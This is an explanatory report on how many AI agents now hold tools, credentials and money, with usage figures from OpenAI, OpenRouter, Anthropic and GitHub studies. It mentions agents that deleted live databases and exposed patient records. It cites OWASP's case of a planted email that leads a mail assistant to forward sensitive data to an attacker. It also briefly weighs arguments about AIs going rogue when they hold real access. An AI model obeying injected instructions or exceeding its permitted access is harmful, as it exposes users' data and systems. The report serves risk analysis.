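# How widely AI systems are now deployed with tools, credentials and money

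## What gives an AI system the power to act, and why does it matter how many have it?

An AI agent is an AI model set up with software tools so that it can take several steps towards a task, whereas a chatbot only replies. The model is usually a large language model, which on its own can only produce text. Since 2024, AI companies and their customers have connected models to command lines, web browsers, company databases and payment services, and people now use the resulting agents for tasks such as fixing software, sorting email and buying things.

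No one has settled exactly what separates a chatbot from an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. That definition is workable, but it groups a model that can run a calculation with one that can empty a bank account. A useful count has to separate the two, which requires understanding how a program that only writes text can act.

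### The agent loop

If a language model writes "delete the file", the file is deleted only if another program recognises the request and carries it out. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer supplies a list of tools and specifies the inputs each one takes. Instead of an ordinary reply, the model can then output a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The developer's program runs the operation and sends the result back to the model as further input.

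In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) works through a small example. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

1. Codex, running on the user's computer, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools (among them a shell, which runs typed commands), a note on which folders Codex may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request.
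2. Codex sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs a tool call: run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file's contents.
3. Codex runs the command and appends the call and its output to the prompt.
4. Codex sends the longer prompt to the model, which now has the contents of the file to work from. If more work remains, the model outputs another call and Codex goes back to step 3. Writing the diagram into the file takes at least one more call.
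5. Once the model outputs an ordinary message with no call in it, here a report that the diagram is in place, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

A single request can repeat this loop hundreds of times. A computer-use agent, which operates a browser or desktop as a person does, runs the same loop, but its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and the results are screenshots. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a few common tools, including a shell, a text editor, a desktop and a browser. It has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these tools, so Claude calls them more reliably than a developer's own equivalents.

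This division of labour makes agents hard to count. The great majority of Claude's tool calls go to tools that customers wrote, and the customers' software carries them out. Anthropic can see a request for a financial trade and the reply, but it acknowledges that it cannot determine whether the trade took place.

### Tools, credentials, resources and approval

How much a model in such a loop can do depends on the tools it can call, the credentials it holds, the money and computing power it can use, and whether a person has to approve each step. These can vary independently, so an agent can have many tools but no money.

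An AI system's tools determine what actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools, sorts them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Tools also vary in breadth. A tool that sends cryptocurrency through one exchange can do only that, whereas a tool that moves a mouse can do more or less anything a person could do at that computer.

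Often, though, a tool is useless without a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a login session, or a key that identifies one program to another. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the files if the user switches on a dedicated Drive tool. Otherwise it needs the user's login to reach them through a browser, or an access token to reach them by running code. Anthropic found that when Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped of its own accord, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access.

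Resources are the simplest of the four. An agent with a payment tool can't buy anything if its account is empty. Computing power is also a limit, because each pass through the loop requires another run of the model. Whoever pays for those runs decides how long an agent can keep going and how many copies can work at once.

Whether an AI system needs approval before it acts depends on its settings. The same coding agent, with the same tools and passwords, can pause for confirmation before each command or run without stopping. In Claude Code, the option that skips confirmation is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment. It depends on the model's behaviour, the user's oversight habits and the product's design, so testing the model alone will not reveal it.

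Security specialists arrived at nearly the same division by looking at how things go wrong. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used ranking of risks in applications built on language models, describes an assistant with access to someone's mailbox. The assistant's job is to summarise incoming mail, but the plugin that its developer chose can also send mail. An attacker writes an email containing instructions aimed at the model, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have prevented this:

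- a plugin that can only read mail (tools);
- a login that permits only reading (credentials);
- a rule that the user must press "send" on every message (approval).

This scheme has no separate category for money, though a spending limit would presumably count as a permission. The three remedies also differ in reliability. A read-only login restricts the model whatever it outputs, while a rule that a person must press "send" works only if that person pays attention. OWASP therefore advises developers to enforce permissions in the mail server or database itself rather than let the model judge what it may do. For the ranking's next edition, OWASP (2026) checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents and moved excessive agency up from sixth place to third.

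### Four access levels

For counting purposes a rough scale of access is more practical than a separate score for each ingredient. The scale below runs from 0 to 3 and records what a deployment can reach. It leaves approval aside, because a person who confirms every payment does not change the fact that the agent can make payments. One and the same model can sit at any level:

- **Level 0**, conversation only. Someone asks the model for a soup recipe and the model writes one. A person has to do the cooking.
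- **Level 1**, tools that only read or compute. The model searches the web for the recipe and summarises what it finds.
- **Level 2**, tools that change things in a contained workspace. The model edits a test copy of a program. In the typical run that Together AI, a company that hosts AI models, describes in its documentation, the model reads the code, runs a failing test, edits the file and runs the test again. If the edit is bad, the developer can throw the copy away.
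- **Level 3**, credentials or funds that change live systems, accounts or money. The model alters records in a company's live customer database, and a mistake reaches the customers.

Deployments at level 3 are "high-leverage", meaning that a wrong or hostile action there has consequences outside the conversation and its workspace. Stein cites agents in ordinary commercial use that have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Anthropic sampled roughly one million tool calls, including some that released bug fixes to live web applications and some that traded cryptocurrency, although an unknown share of the riskier calls were probably tests.

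The scale is imprecise. An agent that only reads medical records belongs at level 1, yet a leak from it could do more harm than many level 3 mistakes. The limits on a "contained" workspace can also be incomplete. Codex confines its own shell to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover third-party tools, which must enforce their own limits. A developer who adds a tool with write access to the live database moves the agent from level 2 to level 3 without changing the model or switching products.

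Published statistics rarely separate these levels. Stein's "action" category includes both editing a document and moving cryptocurrency, so it combines levels 2 and 3. Product names are not much help in telling the levels apart either. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, treats ChatGPT as the conversational product and Codex as the agent. But in one week of June 2026, about a fifth of exchanges with ChatGPT involved a tool call, and about two fifths of exchanges with Codex did not.

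### Why the number matters

The size of the level 3 class bears on an argument about catastrophic risk. Language models can behave inconsistently in conversation, with one apparent aim in one chat and another in the next. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* observes that a system that is not a coherent agent can tend towards some outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about, which would make it bad at conspiring. But a chat gives a model few opportunities to gain power, apart from influencing the person reading, so inconsistency there may reveal little about how it would behave with better opportunities. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) also focuses on cases where an AI has real opportunities, but in support of a more hopeful view. He argues that an AI's motives can be strange, provided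 they lead to safe behaviour on the inputs that give it a genuine option to go rogue. Even so, an AI whose aims varied across millions of chats could still be dangerous if its aims were bad and consistent wherever it held credentials, money or control of live systems. Measurement is needed to establish whether those cases are a few specialised deployments or a large part of all AI use.

### Where things stood in 2024

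AI systems with the power to act were not yet widely used at the end of 2024. Most people used AI by chatting with it, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) described even the best models as "trapped behind information silos and legacy systems". Start-ups such as Replit and Cognition had coding agents, but OpenAI did not release Codex until April 2025. In October 2024, the leading public model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

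That model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to offer computer use to the public. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), published on 22 October, Anthropic called the feature experimental, "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9% using only screenshots, nearly double the next-best system's 7.8%. There was no ready-made product for ordinary users. As the programmer Simon Willison explained the same day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), developers had to supply the computer and send the model screenshots.

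A month later, on 25 November, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Until then, developers had needed a custom connector for every new source of data. With MCP, a company could write one small program, called an MCP server, that let any AI application that followed the standard use its service. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, and OpenAI and Google later adopted MCP too. Stein's records begin in the month MCP launched. Judging by downloads, action tools accounted for 27% of tool use that month, and tools that only read or analysed accounted for the rest.

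### What "default" could mean

Whether acting with real access has since become the default way to use AI depends on what "default" means. The most natural reading is that most users do it, but counting users gives someone who asks for one recipe a month the same weight as an engineer who runs agents all day. Counting output tokens, the pieces of text that models generate, corrects for this by measuring how much work the models do, but it favours agents because they generate a lot of text while completing a task. The two measures can differ greatly. Among people with personal OpenAI accounts, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% had used Codex in the preceding four weeks, while Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens.

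Revenue is a third possible measure. It shows what customers will pay for, and so what AI companies have reason to build next, but revenue from a subscription that covers both chat and agents is hard to divide between the two. One could also ask whether most organisations have deployed agents, but this would count a firm with a single pilot project the same as a firm with thousands of agents in daily operation.

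Software people usually use "default" more narrowly, to mean the setting a product ships with. This definition can give the opposite answer from the others. In early 2026, for example, Claude Code was built to take actions but required the user to approve each one unless the user changed the settings.

All five readings leave out the consequences of what an agent can do. An agent with write access to a hospital's patient records adds only one organisation, perhaps a few users and a small number of tokens to the totals.

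## How many people use agents, and how much of AI's work do agents do?

About one in thirty of OpenAI's weekly users now uses an agent. These users account for a far larger share of the text its models generate, though estimates of that share vary widely with the method of counting. This section starts with OpenAI because it offers a chatbot and agents to the same customers and has published figures for both. Evidence from elsewhere is less complete, but some of it suggests that agents do more of AI's work than OpenAI's figures imply.

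### A user count that changed its meaning

Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased at least sixfold between early 2026 and June, though the starting figure is somewhat uncertain. 虎嗅's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives about 600,000 at the start of the year. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported a company figure of more than 1.6 million, over triple the number before a new model came out in early February, which implies about half a million before the release. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published on 2 June, reports more than 5 million, over six times the number when Codex's desktop app launched in February, which implies about 800,000 at the launch. All these figures are for Codex alone.

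On 9 July OpenAI folded the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for research, documents and other office tasks. From then on it reported user milestones for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. The total passed 6 million on 12 July and 8 million within days, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

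字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), a commentary from 16 July, the day OpenAI announced 9 million active users, complained that outsiders could not tell what the number meant. OpenAI had not explained what a person must do to count as active, or over what period. Outsiders also could not tell how many of the new users were existing ChatGPT users who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. Part of the surge came from promotion, as OpenAI reset customers' usage allowances at several of the milestones and suspended the five-hour usage limit on its paid plans.

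The count rose to 10 million later in July and 20 million in August. 虎嗅's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) attributes the 20 million to Codex, citing its head, Thibault Sottiaux. But it also cites internal data, obtained by CNBC, that give about 20 million for OpenAI's coding and office agents combined, so the August figure probably covers both. On 29 September, OpenAI announced at its developer conference that the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), published on 17 October, gives the newest figure, more than 40 million, but takes it from a history of Codex by the media company Every.

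The number rose from 5 million to 40 million partly because more people took up Codex and partly because OpenAI began counting a second product, inside an app that already had a billion users. I would still use the later figure to count agent users, because someone who gives ChatGPT Work a folder of spreadsheets and a goal is using an agent. The boundary between the products is also blurry, since both can read files, call tools and run long tasks.

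OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products, so 40 million users is 3.3% of the total. In early summer the share was about 0.5%, or 5 million out of about a billion.

### Under 1% of users, a sixth of the output

Johnston and colleagues used OpenAI's logs up to 11 June, a month before ChatGPT Work existed. They compared individual users (on personal plans from Free to Pro), organisational users (on Business and Enterprise plans) and OpenAI's own workers. They counted anyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days as active. For each group, they calculated the share of active users who had used Codex at least once in that period, and the share of output tokens that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT.

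| Population | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex | Codex output per Codex user, compared with ChatGPT output per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% | at least 20 times |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% | about 10 times |
| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% | about 500 times |

The last column follows from the other two. If 1,000 active individual users generate a million output tokens, Codex produces 165,000 of them. At most 10 of those users used Codex, so it produces at least 16,500 tokens per Codex user. ChatGPT produces the other 835,000, or 835 per active user. Dividing 16,500 by 835 gives about 20, and the true ratio is higher if fewer than 10 people used Codex. In general, if a share *u* of active users used Codex and Codex generated a share *t* of the tokens, the ratio is *t* / (*u* × (1 − *t*)). For organisations, that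 is 0.633 / (0.173 × 0.367), or about 10.

People who take up a coding agent early were probably heavy users of ChatGPT already, so someone who moves from ChatGPT to Codex wouldn't necessarily generate 20 times as much text. The lower ratio in organisations fits that explanation, since a group that includes a sixth of all users is likely to contain more casual ones.

Tokens are also a crude measure of work. An agent that writes a faulty fix, tests it and rewrites it generates more tokens than one that gets the fix right the first time. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but the researchers' output probably didn't grow that much.

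The June token shares predate most of the growth in agent users, who went from about 0.5% of OpenAI's weekly users in early summer to 3.3% in October. If the new agent users generated as much per person as the June users did, and chat use per person stayed the same, agents' share of output on personal accounts would have risen from 16.5% to about 57%. If the average agent user generated only half as much as in June, the share would be about 40%. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the calculation applies company-wide user growth to personal accounts. People who tried a new mode in ChatGPT probably use agents less than people who installed a coding tool in the spring, which favours the lower estimate or something below it. Still, a share of a third or more is plausible.

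### Totals and averages

Johnston and colleagues report that, among engineers in organisations outside OpenAI, Codex generated 88.3% of all output tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. The first figure is Codex's share of all the engineers' tokens combined, while the second is the average of its share for each engineer.

Suppose a firm has four engineers. Three use only ChatGPT and generate 100 tokens each. The fourth uses only Codex and generates 2,300. Codex's share of each engineer's tokens is 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which averages 25%. But Codex produced 2,300 of the firm's 2,600 tokens, or 88%. One heavy user can roughly produce the pattern in the data.

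The same gap appears among legal staff, at much lower levels of Codex use. In firms with identifiable job titles, Codex produced 17.6% of all tokens generated for legal staff, but its share for the average legal user was only 1.9%. In both law and engineering, most of the gap comes from people who have not used Codex at all.

The pooled share is the right measure of how much of AI's work agents do, but it is a poor guide to how people work. Many engineers had not yet used an agent, although a reader who saw only the 88.3% might conclude that engineers had stopped using chatbots. The average is rising quickly, and the 26.8% for engineers was five times its level at the start of the year.

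### Does OpenAI's own staff show where everyone else is heading?

The two methods give similar results inside OpenAI, where Codex produces 99.8% of all tokens and more than 85% of the average worker's tokens. Through August 2025, the average worker spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex. Engineers passed 50% by December. Legal and recruiting staff were still close to zero in January 2026, reached about 20% by early April, and then rose to 75% within a month.

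OpenAI treats this as a forecast, writing that it "is likely to be what the future of work looks like". Some evidence supports this. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's internal usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of its organisational customers in June 2026, with engineers well ahead of everyone else in both. If customers follow the same path, they are less than a year behind. The late adopters also moved quickly, even though they included lawyers and recruiters, who might have been expected to hold out.

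But the conditions were unusual. OpenAI's workers have no limits on how much AI they use, they know the models well, and the company ran training sessions as part of a push to get every department using Codex. The study also gives reason to doubt that other companies will quickly match this usage. Its authors argue that if adoption depended only on the model's capability, usage would be similar wherever the same model is available. Usage differs enormously, so other things must matter, such as whether the agent can reach the relevant files and whether anyone has time to check its work. An ordinary law firm can buy the same model, but it will have to pay for the tokens and won't have the tool's developers on site.

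### What OpenAI's logs leave out

Every figure in the study comes from OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. Two of the authors hold university posts but contributed as paid contractors for the company, and no outsider can check the logs. That is a reason for caution about the more flattering results, such as the 137-fold growth in individual users who are not developers, which starts from an undisclosed and presumably tiny base. It is less of a reason to doubt that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users had used its agent, because a company promoting its agent has little to gain from reporting such a low share.

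Coverage seems to me the more serious problem.

The study compares only Codex and ChatGPT, so it counts an engineer who asks ChatGPT occasional questions and does all their agent work in Claude Code as someone who only chats. Many engineers may fit that description, since Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅. The study also excludes OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, including agents. Both omissions probably make agents look rarer than they are.

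### Tool calls in ordinary chat

Ordinary chat now involves tools too, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns included at least one tool call. A turn is one user message and everything the model does in response.

The 21.9% is more striking than it looks because ChatGPT had around 200 times as many weekly users as Codex in early summer. Codex could have produced more tool-calling turns than ChatGPT only if its average user sent more than 70 times as many messages a week as the average ChatGPT user, which is hard to believe. So most tool-calling turns in OpenAI's products were probably in chat.

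These uses appear to have been mostly light. The ChatGPT tools mentioned in the footnote are web browsing and code execution, which usually belong at access level 1. Counting turns also hides how much work each one involves, since a Codex turn can contain hundreds of commands but counts the same as a chat turn with a single web search.

The number of tool calls is a poor measure of the shift to agents, because it shows almost nothing about who has given a model the power to change things.

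### Traffic across many companies' models

OpenRouter passes requests from developers and other users to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, so its records cover many companies' products. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of billions of these requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens, most of them from the year to November 2025. They saw each request's length, timing and model, and whether it called a tool, but not its text. They concluded that "agentic inference", the use of models in multi-step loops with tools, had become the default.

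Their evidence supports that claim but doesn't establish it. One indicator is the share of tokens that went through reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That share rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half. But a reasoning model can also be used to answer a trivia question. The leading new models of 2025 were reasoning models, so the share would have risen as people upgraded, even if they had gone on chatting as before.

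Tool calls are better evidence of agent use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the share of tokens from requests ending in a tool call rose over the year. They didn't count requests where a tool was available but the model didn't end by calling it. This measure picks up agents well because in an agent loop with ten passes, the first nine requests end in a tool call and only the last ends in an ordinary message.

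Token totals are hard to compare because they don't all count the same things. OpenAI's study counted only output. OpenRouter's totals also include input, the text that models read, and an agent reads the same text repeatedly. If each pass through the loop adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, the first request sends 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and the tenth 10,000. The ten requests add up to 55,000 input tokens, although the final transcript contains only 10,000. By late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so its totals are overwhelmingly input.

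Counting tokens, as OpenRouter does, inflates agents' share relative to OpenAI's method, especially for programming. Programming grew from roughly 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. Requests that involve writing or debugging code routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, while other kinds of request have stayed short. The same behaviour would therefore produce a higher number by OpenRouter's measure, so the 50% is not directly comparable with the 16.5% for OpenAI's individual users.

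Aubakirova and colleagues also write that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop", but their figures make this doubtful. They report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. If programming accounts for about half of the tokens, it therefore makes up only a fifth to a quarter of requests. Some of the remaining requests surely come from agents too, but some of the programming requests are just questions about code. The averages and token shares don't establish what the median request looks like.

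Unlike most people, OpenRouter's customers choose among hundreds of models, and the sample excludes use of ChatGPT and Claude through their own apps. Roleplay accounts for more than half of the tokens that go to open-weight models on the platform, which is probably not true of AI use in general. An automated classifier assigns the categories by reading up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. Consistent tagging began only in May 2025, so it is a little unclear how the 11% for "early 2025" was measured.

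Employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study and describe the platform as representative. It is safer to read the data as evidence about developers and enthusiasts. By the end of 2025, before most of Codex's growth, coding and tool use dominated the text that models processed for these users.

### What customers pay for

Agents look much more important by revenue than by number of users. Annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was about $2.5 billion in February 2026. It passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was about $65 billion by the end of July. The dates don't quite match, but Claude Code evidently brought in about a fifth of the company's revenue.

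Claude Code's growth has since slowed. The data firm TickerTrends put it at 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex. According to the article, growth slowed because Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by the end of July, and CNBC reported that its business revenue had grown by about 50% since the start of the quarter, compared with 35% for the company as a whole. That growth coincided with the surge in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but business customers also pay for ordinary ChatGPT, and 虎嗅 notes that no public data shows how many of Codex's new users have become high-paying corporate customers. The number of users is also a poor guide to revenue. In the second quarter, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and Anthropic took in $11.6 billion,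 even though OpenAI's weekly users were approaching or had reached a billion.

A fifth is probably a low estimate of agents' share of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the company's income comes from selling access to its models through the API, where customers pay for tokens whether the model is answering questions on a help page or operating a billing system. Some of that income certainly comes from agents. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's models received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, and Anthropic counts its revenue from coding tools that other companies build on Claude as API sales, not as Claude Code sales.

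## What can coding agents reach, and how far have they spread?

A coding agent on a developer's own computer can usually reach most of what the developer can, often including the live product. Most professional developers now use coding agents. It is much less clear how many of those agents could change a live product, because researchers have mostly studied who uses agents and for what, and have rarely checked which passwords are on the machine.

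### What an agent inherits from a developer

Some coding agents can run any shell command, while others allow only a short list of them. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in a study of agents on GitHub, the website where most programmers share code. An agent with an unrestricted shell needs few other tools, since a programmer can do almost anything by typing commands.

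An operating system normally gives a program the same permissions as the person who started it. If a developer starts an agent on her work computer, the agent can read her files and run any program she can, unless a sandbox or some other setting prevents it. Those files probably include saved credentials. Developers upload code and log in to servers many times a day, so their computers tend to store a key for the code repository, a login for the company's cloud provider and perhaps a database password in a settings file. The model doesn't have to see these credentials to use them. If it outputs a command that uploads code, for example, the upload program finds the key itself.

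Many companies connect their repository to a pipeline that automatically tests and publishes new code. The pipeline has its own credentials, so an agent that can change the main copy of the code can also change the live website without having credentials for the server.

An agent in an isolated cloud workspace can reach much less. The provider creates a temporary computer, copies the repository onto it and runs the agent there, while Maria's email, other projects and saved logins stay on her own machine. The agent typically gets permission to propose changes to one repository, but developers do add other access. To properly test code that uses a database, for example, they need a database, and the quickest solution is sometimes to supply the password for the real one.

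### One bug fix, from request to release

Suppose Maria's company runs an online shop that applies discount codes twice. She asks an agent to fix the bug and get the fix to customers.

1. The agent searches the code and finds the function that calculates discounts. So far it has only read files (level 1).
2. It edits the function on Maria's computer, writes a test and keeps editing until the test passes (level 2).
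3. It makes a commit, which is a saved and labelled set of changes. Maria can still throw the commit away (level 2).
4. It uploads the commit to a separate branch on GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main copy. This step uses Maria's GitHub credential and her colleagues can see the result, but the shop still runs the old code (level 2, just about).
5. Someone merges the pull request into the main copy. The pipeline runs the tests and publishes the new version, and customers now pay whatever the new code calculates (level 3).

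The fix moves from level 2 to level 3 when it is merged. The agent's own work stays at level 2 if a colleague does the merging, but an agent that can merge, or upload straight to the main copy, can reach level 3 with one short command.

However, the access levels describe what a deployment can reach. If the agent's shell could use a saved key to the live shop, the deployment was already at level 3 in step 1, when the agent was only reading files. By that standard, a lot of routine bug-fixing is high-leverage, and statistics on what people ask agents to do will miss much of it.

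### From completing lines to taking on tasks

Most AI coding tools had none of this access in 2024. GitHub Copilot and its rivals completed the line or block a developer was typing, or answered questions in a side panel. Robbes and colleagues initially included 2024 in their analysis, but later dropped the year because they found so little agent use. Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, began to offer agent-like features in 2025, and traces of agents on GitHub multiplied from March of that year.

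General surveys of AI use obscure this change because they count someone who used autocomplete in 2024 and an agent in 2026 as using "AI tools" both times. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, reported in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But only 31% of respondents used agents at work in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported that the figure was 59% in April 2026 and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%.

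The April survey had only 1,100 respondents, and they may have differed from the earlier group. The share who used no AI assistance of any kind also rose, from 14% to 21%, which conflicts with everything else known about the period. Agent use has surely grown, but exactly how much is uncertain.

Users are also giving coding agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person working without AI. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one, so the typical request may have grown less than these figures suggest.

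### Traces on GitHub

Coding agents, unlike autocomplete, leave traces in the projects they work on. Many projects now contain a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md with instructions for agents. Claude Code can list itself as co-author of a commit, and Copilot's agent starts its branch names with "copilot/". Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 such signs for 63 agents and searched 128,018 public projects for them. They included only projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and some recent activity, which excluded most toy projects and abandoned experiments.

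They found signs of agents in 22–29% of these projects in February 2026. An earlier paper by the same team, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), put the share at 15–19% in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, put it at 26–33% by April 2026.

The lower end of each range counts projects with at least one sign of agent use, and the upper end adds an estimate of what the search missed. In April, 18,768 of 127,670 projects had an agent file or mentioned one in their list of files to keep out of the repository. Of these, 64.7% had a commit or pull request marked as an agent's, so a search of commits and pull requests alone would have missed about a third of them. Another 15,015 projects had marked commits but no agent file. If marks are equally common among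 all projects that use agents without an agent file, there are 15,015 / 0.647, or about 23,200, of those projects. Adding the 18,768 gives 33% of the sample. Developers who keep agent files out of a project may well strip the marks from their commits too, in which case 33% is still too low.

The measure also tends to overstate adoption, because one sign of agent use is enough and signs accumulate. A project where someone tried an agent once in 2025 can still count as an adopter in 2026. Mistaken identifications are a smaller problem. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found 8 clear errors among 397 commits and 1 among 398 pull requests.

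Agents are far more common in new projects. Among 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, Robbes and colleagues found signs of agents in 72–76%. Of the new projects with these signs, 41% had them in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older ones. But the sample isn't representative of new software. Projects had to reach 100 commits within about seven months, which is easier with an agent, and a very large share of them are tools for building or running AI agents. One developer accounts for 110 of the projects with signs of agents, more than Microsoft.

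Much agent activity probably goes undetected. In the new projects, commits with no agent mark added a median of 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older projects. Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits in the new projects with the marks switched off, because they find it implausible that people suddenly began to write three times as much per commit.

Raw totals are even harder to interpret. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, counts 136.1 million agent-attributed commits and pull requests on public GitHub by late August 2026, 77% of them from Claude Code. It counts Codex's work in pull requests, each of which can contain many commits, but counts a Replit commit for every prompt. The total shows that agent-written code is now common, but the shares depend heavily on how each product labels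 its work. All of these counts leave out private repositories, where companies keep most of the code that runs their live systems.

### Inside 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic can observe work in private repositories when people use Claude Code for it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only aggregate results. They checked the classifications against automatic records where they could. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes.

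In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and each sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In about 2% of sessions, prompts set off more than 100 actions each on average. People make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, while Claude makes about 80% of the execution decisions, including which commands to run. In the online shop example, Maria would decide that the fix should go live, and the agent would probably choose the command to publish it.

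Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This figure measures how long Claude Code was running, whether or not the user was paying attention to it. Running time can exceed 24 hours a day if someone runs several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues, who add up overlapping runs, found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of Codex activity a day.

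Over the whole period, 56% of sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents. Another 17% consisted of operating software, 14% of planning or exploring, and 13% of analysing data or writing documents. Between October and April, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while analysing data and writing documents together rose from about 10% to 20%, and operating software rose from 14% to 21%.

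Operating software includes deploying it, configuring it, running pipelines and monitoring systems. It is the study's closest measure of level 3 work, but a rough one. It includes running a data pipeline on a laptop, where a failure might affect nobody else. Because each session gets a single label, one in which an agent fixes a bug and then publishes the fix may count only as fixing.

The study also excludes sessions that ran through other companies' code editors or inside automated systems with no person present. Anthropic calls this non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity". An agent built into a company's publishing pipeline would be excluded, so the study probably leaves out many of the agents with the most access.

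#### What non-programmers achieved

The model could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer.

In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs achieved "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29% of the time. Verified success requires a judgement that the user got what they wanted and firm evidence, such as passing tests. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. After adjusting for the kind and estimated value of the work, Anthropic found that novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate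 skill or above. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert at that task without knowing the programming language.

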